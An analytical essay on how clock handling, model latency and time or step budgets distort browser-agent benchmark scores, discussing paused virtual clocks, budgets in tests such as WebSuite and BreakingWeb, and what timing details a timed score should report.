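The overall scores also don't show how much of the gap came from timing. Thomas and colleagues report particular difficulty with precise timing, but their agents had other problems too. Claude, for example, refused to tick a box confirming that it was human. The harness also made timing harder by prompting the models to write down what had changed and reason about the next step before every action, which is sensible for a logic puzzle but a serious handicap in an arcade game.

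Thomas and colleagues describe their test as free of outside dependencies and network effects. This is true of the pages, which run entirely in the browser. But when the model runs on a remote server, its replies still cross a network, and a delay might make the agent hit an obstacle it would otherwise clear.

### Stopping the page while the model thinks

A tester who controls the page can remove this problem by pausing it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, using Playwright's virtual clock in place of the page's normal clock. They were training a model to write web pages, mainly small games, and used an agent to play each game and a second model to judge it. Without the pause, a good game might have looked broken because the agent was slow.

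The harness loads the game, stops the clock and takes a screenshot. Because the clock is stopped, a falling ball stays in mid-air while the model decides what to do. The harness then carries out the action and moves the clock forward. A quick click advances it by 50 milliseconds, and holding down a key advances it by the duration the agent chose. The harness then takes another screenshot and the cycle repeats. The agent can also choose to wait for a given number of milliseconds.

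This method removes the delay, but the agent must still decide when to act. An agent that jumps too early still hits the obstacle, and Wang and colleagues have a separate category for actions that were reasonable but mistimed. They used the method to judge pages, not to rank agents, but it would suit a test of whether an agent can predict where a moving object will be.

Pausing the clock while the model thinks doesn't suit a test that counts entries. If each entry moved the clock forward by only 50 milliseconds, an agent could make 2,400 of them in a 120-second symbol task. The tester could instead move the clock forward two seconds per entry, but then every agent would make 60 entries and the score would measure only accuracy. Pausing the clock also has no effect on other people's servers. If a railway's website holds a seat for ten minutes, those minutes keep passing while the model thinks.

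### Budgets that only end the run

Most browser tests limit time or steps simply because a run has to end. *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) allowed 90 seconds for short tasks, such as turning on a switch, and 300 seconds for longer ones, such as ordering a laptop. In early trials, agents often failed to stop and clicked the same element dozens of times. The limits let Li and Waldo measure whether an agent could do a task without also requiring it to know when to finish. At eight seconds per action, an agent can take 11 actions in 90 seconds, which is more than enough to turn on a switch.

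In BreakingWeb, the set of websites with deliberate faults, Yin and colleagues limited each run to 40 actions and between 600 and 1,200 seconds, depending on the model. They scored the final state of the database however the run ended, so an agent that ran out of time still passed if it had already made all the right changes. The time limit was generous. People took a median of 82 seconds on their first attempt at a faulty site, and only an agent that averaged more than 15 seconds per action would reach a 600-second limit before using its 40 actions.

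A budget like this affects the results only if agents reach it. Four of the six main agents in BreakingWeb declared themselves finished in at least 99% of the runs with faults, so more time would not have helped them. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, declared themselves finished in only about 65%. The rest of their runs ended at a limit or with an error, so a larger budget might have raised their scores.

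Slowness may even help when a page responds late. Some of BreakingWeb's faults cause such delays, and the agent has to wait or try again. These faults lowered the agents' success rates by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 22.9 for all faults. One possible reason is that a page has often finished loading by the time a slow agent takes its next screenshot, but this is only a guess because there were only about 25 such tasks.

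CogArena set the same limit of 1,800 seconds for every experiment. That allowed 112 seconds for each of the 16 word pairs but 18 seconds for each of the 100 trials with moving dots. Turning off the deadlines therefore didn't remove all time pressure, and 30 sessions ran out of time.

Whether a test limits time or the number of entries can also change which agent wins. Suppose agent A makes an entry every four seconds and gets 80% right, while agent B takes eight seconds and gets 98% right. In 120 seconds, A makes 24 correct entries and B makes about 15. If each agent makes 40 entries with no time limit, A gets 32 right and B gets 39.

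### Whether delay belongs in the score

When a test is meant to measure reasoning or memory, delay distorts the score, and repeating the test doesn't average out the error because a slow agent scores low every time. The result also goes out of date when the provider buys new hardware, and another team can't reproduce it without the same servers under the same load. Fernandez and colleagues were right to leave absolute speed out of a study of how agents decide.

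Someone who wants to use an agent may care about the delay itself. A login code can expire, a concert can sell out, or a customer in a live chat can leave before the agent acts, however well it reasons. A test for this purpose should include every source of delay and use the same provider, settings and harness that the user will have.

A score that rises with every second saved, like MiniWoB's, suits few practical tasks. For an agent that files expenses overnight, the difference between four and eight seconds per action hardly matters. Where there is a real deadline, the agent only has to meet it, and finishing earlier adds little.

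The model also causes some of the delay. If one model writes 2,000 tokens before copying a symbol and another writes 20, the second is more efficient on any hardware. Treating all delay as noise would hide this difference. Counting tokens per correct answer would show it regardless of server speed, though only approximately, because models divide text into tokens differently.

Measuring an agent's cognitive speed and measuring its practical usefulness require different tests, and ChildAgentEval's speed subtests do neither well. Their scores include too much server delay to measure cognitive speed, and few people need an agent to copy symbols under a time limit.

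### What to report with a timed score

A reader can interpret a timed score only with some information about the setup:

- the time limit in seconds, and whether the clock runs while the model is thinking;
- the typical delay per action and how much it varied, split into capture, network, model and execution where possible;
- the number of actions allowed per model call, and how much the model wrote before acting;
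- the provider, the date and the number of runs in parallel, since these can affect the speed of the servers;
- the number of attempted and correct entries, and the number of runs that the clock ended.

For longer tasks, testers can also report success at every time limit at once. If an agent completes task *i* correctly after *tᵢ* seconds, and *tᵢ* is infinite for a task it never completes, then

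*S*(*T*) = (number of tasks with *tᵢ* ≤ *T*) / *N*

is the share of the *N* tasks completed within *T* seconds. One set of runs with a generous limit gives the whole curve. A reader who needs an answer within a minute can look up *S*(60), and one who can wait an hour can look at the far end. The curve is only approximate for an agent that knows its time limit, because it might work faster under a shorter one.

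ChildAgentEval already saves timing data, so Shen and colleagues could publish each agent's delay per entry next to its Coding score. They could also repeat the subtest with twice the time. If an agent's correct entries doubled, its low score would mostly reflect the system's speed, and if they hardly changed, the low score would have another cause.
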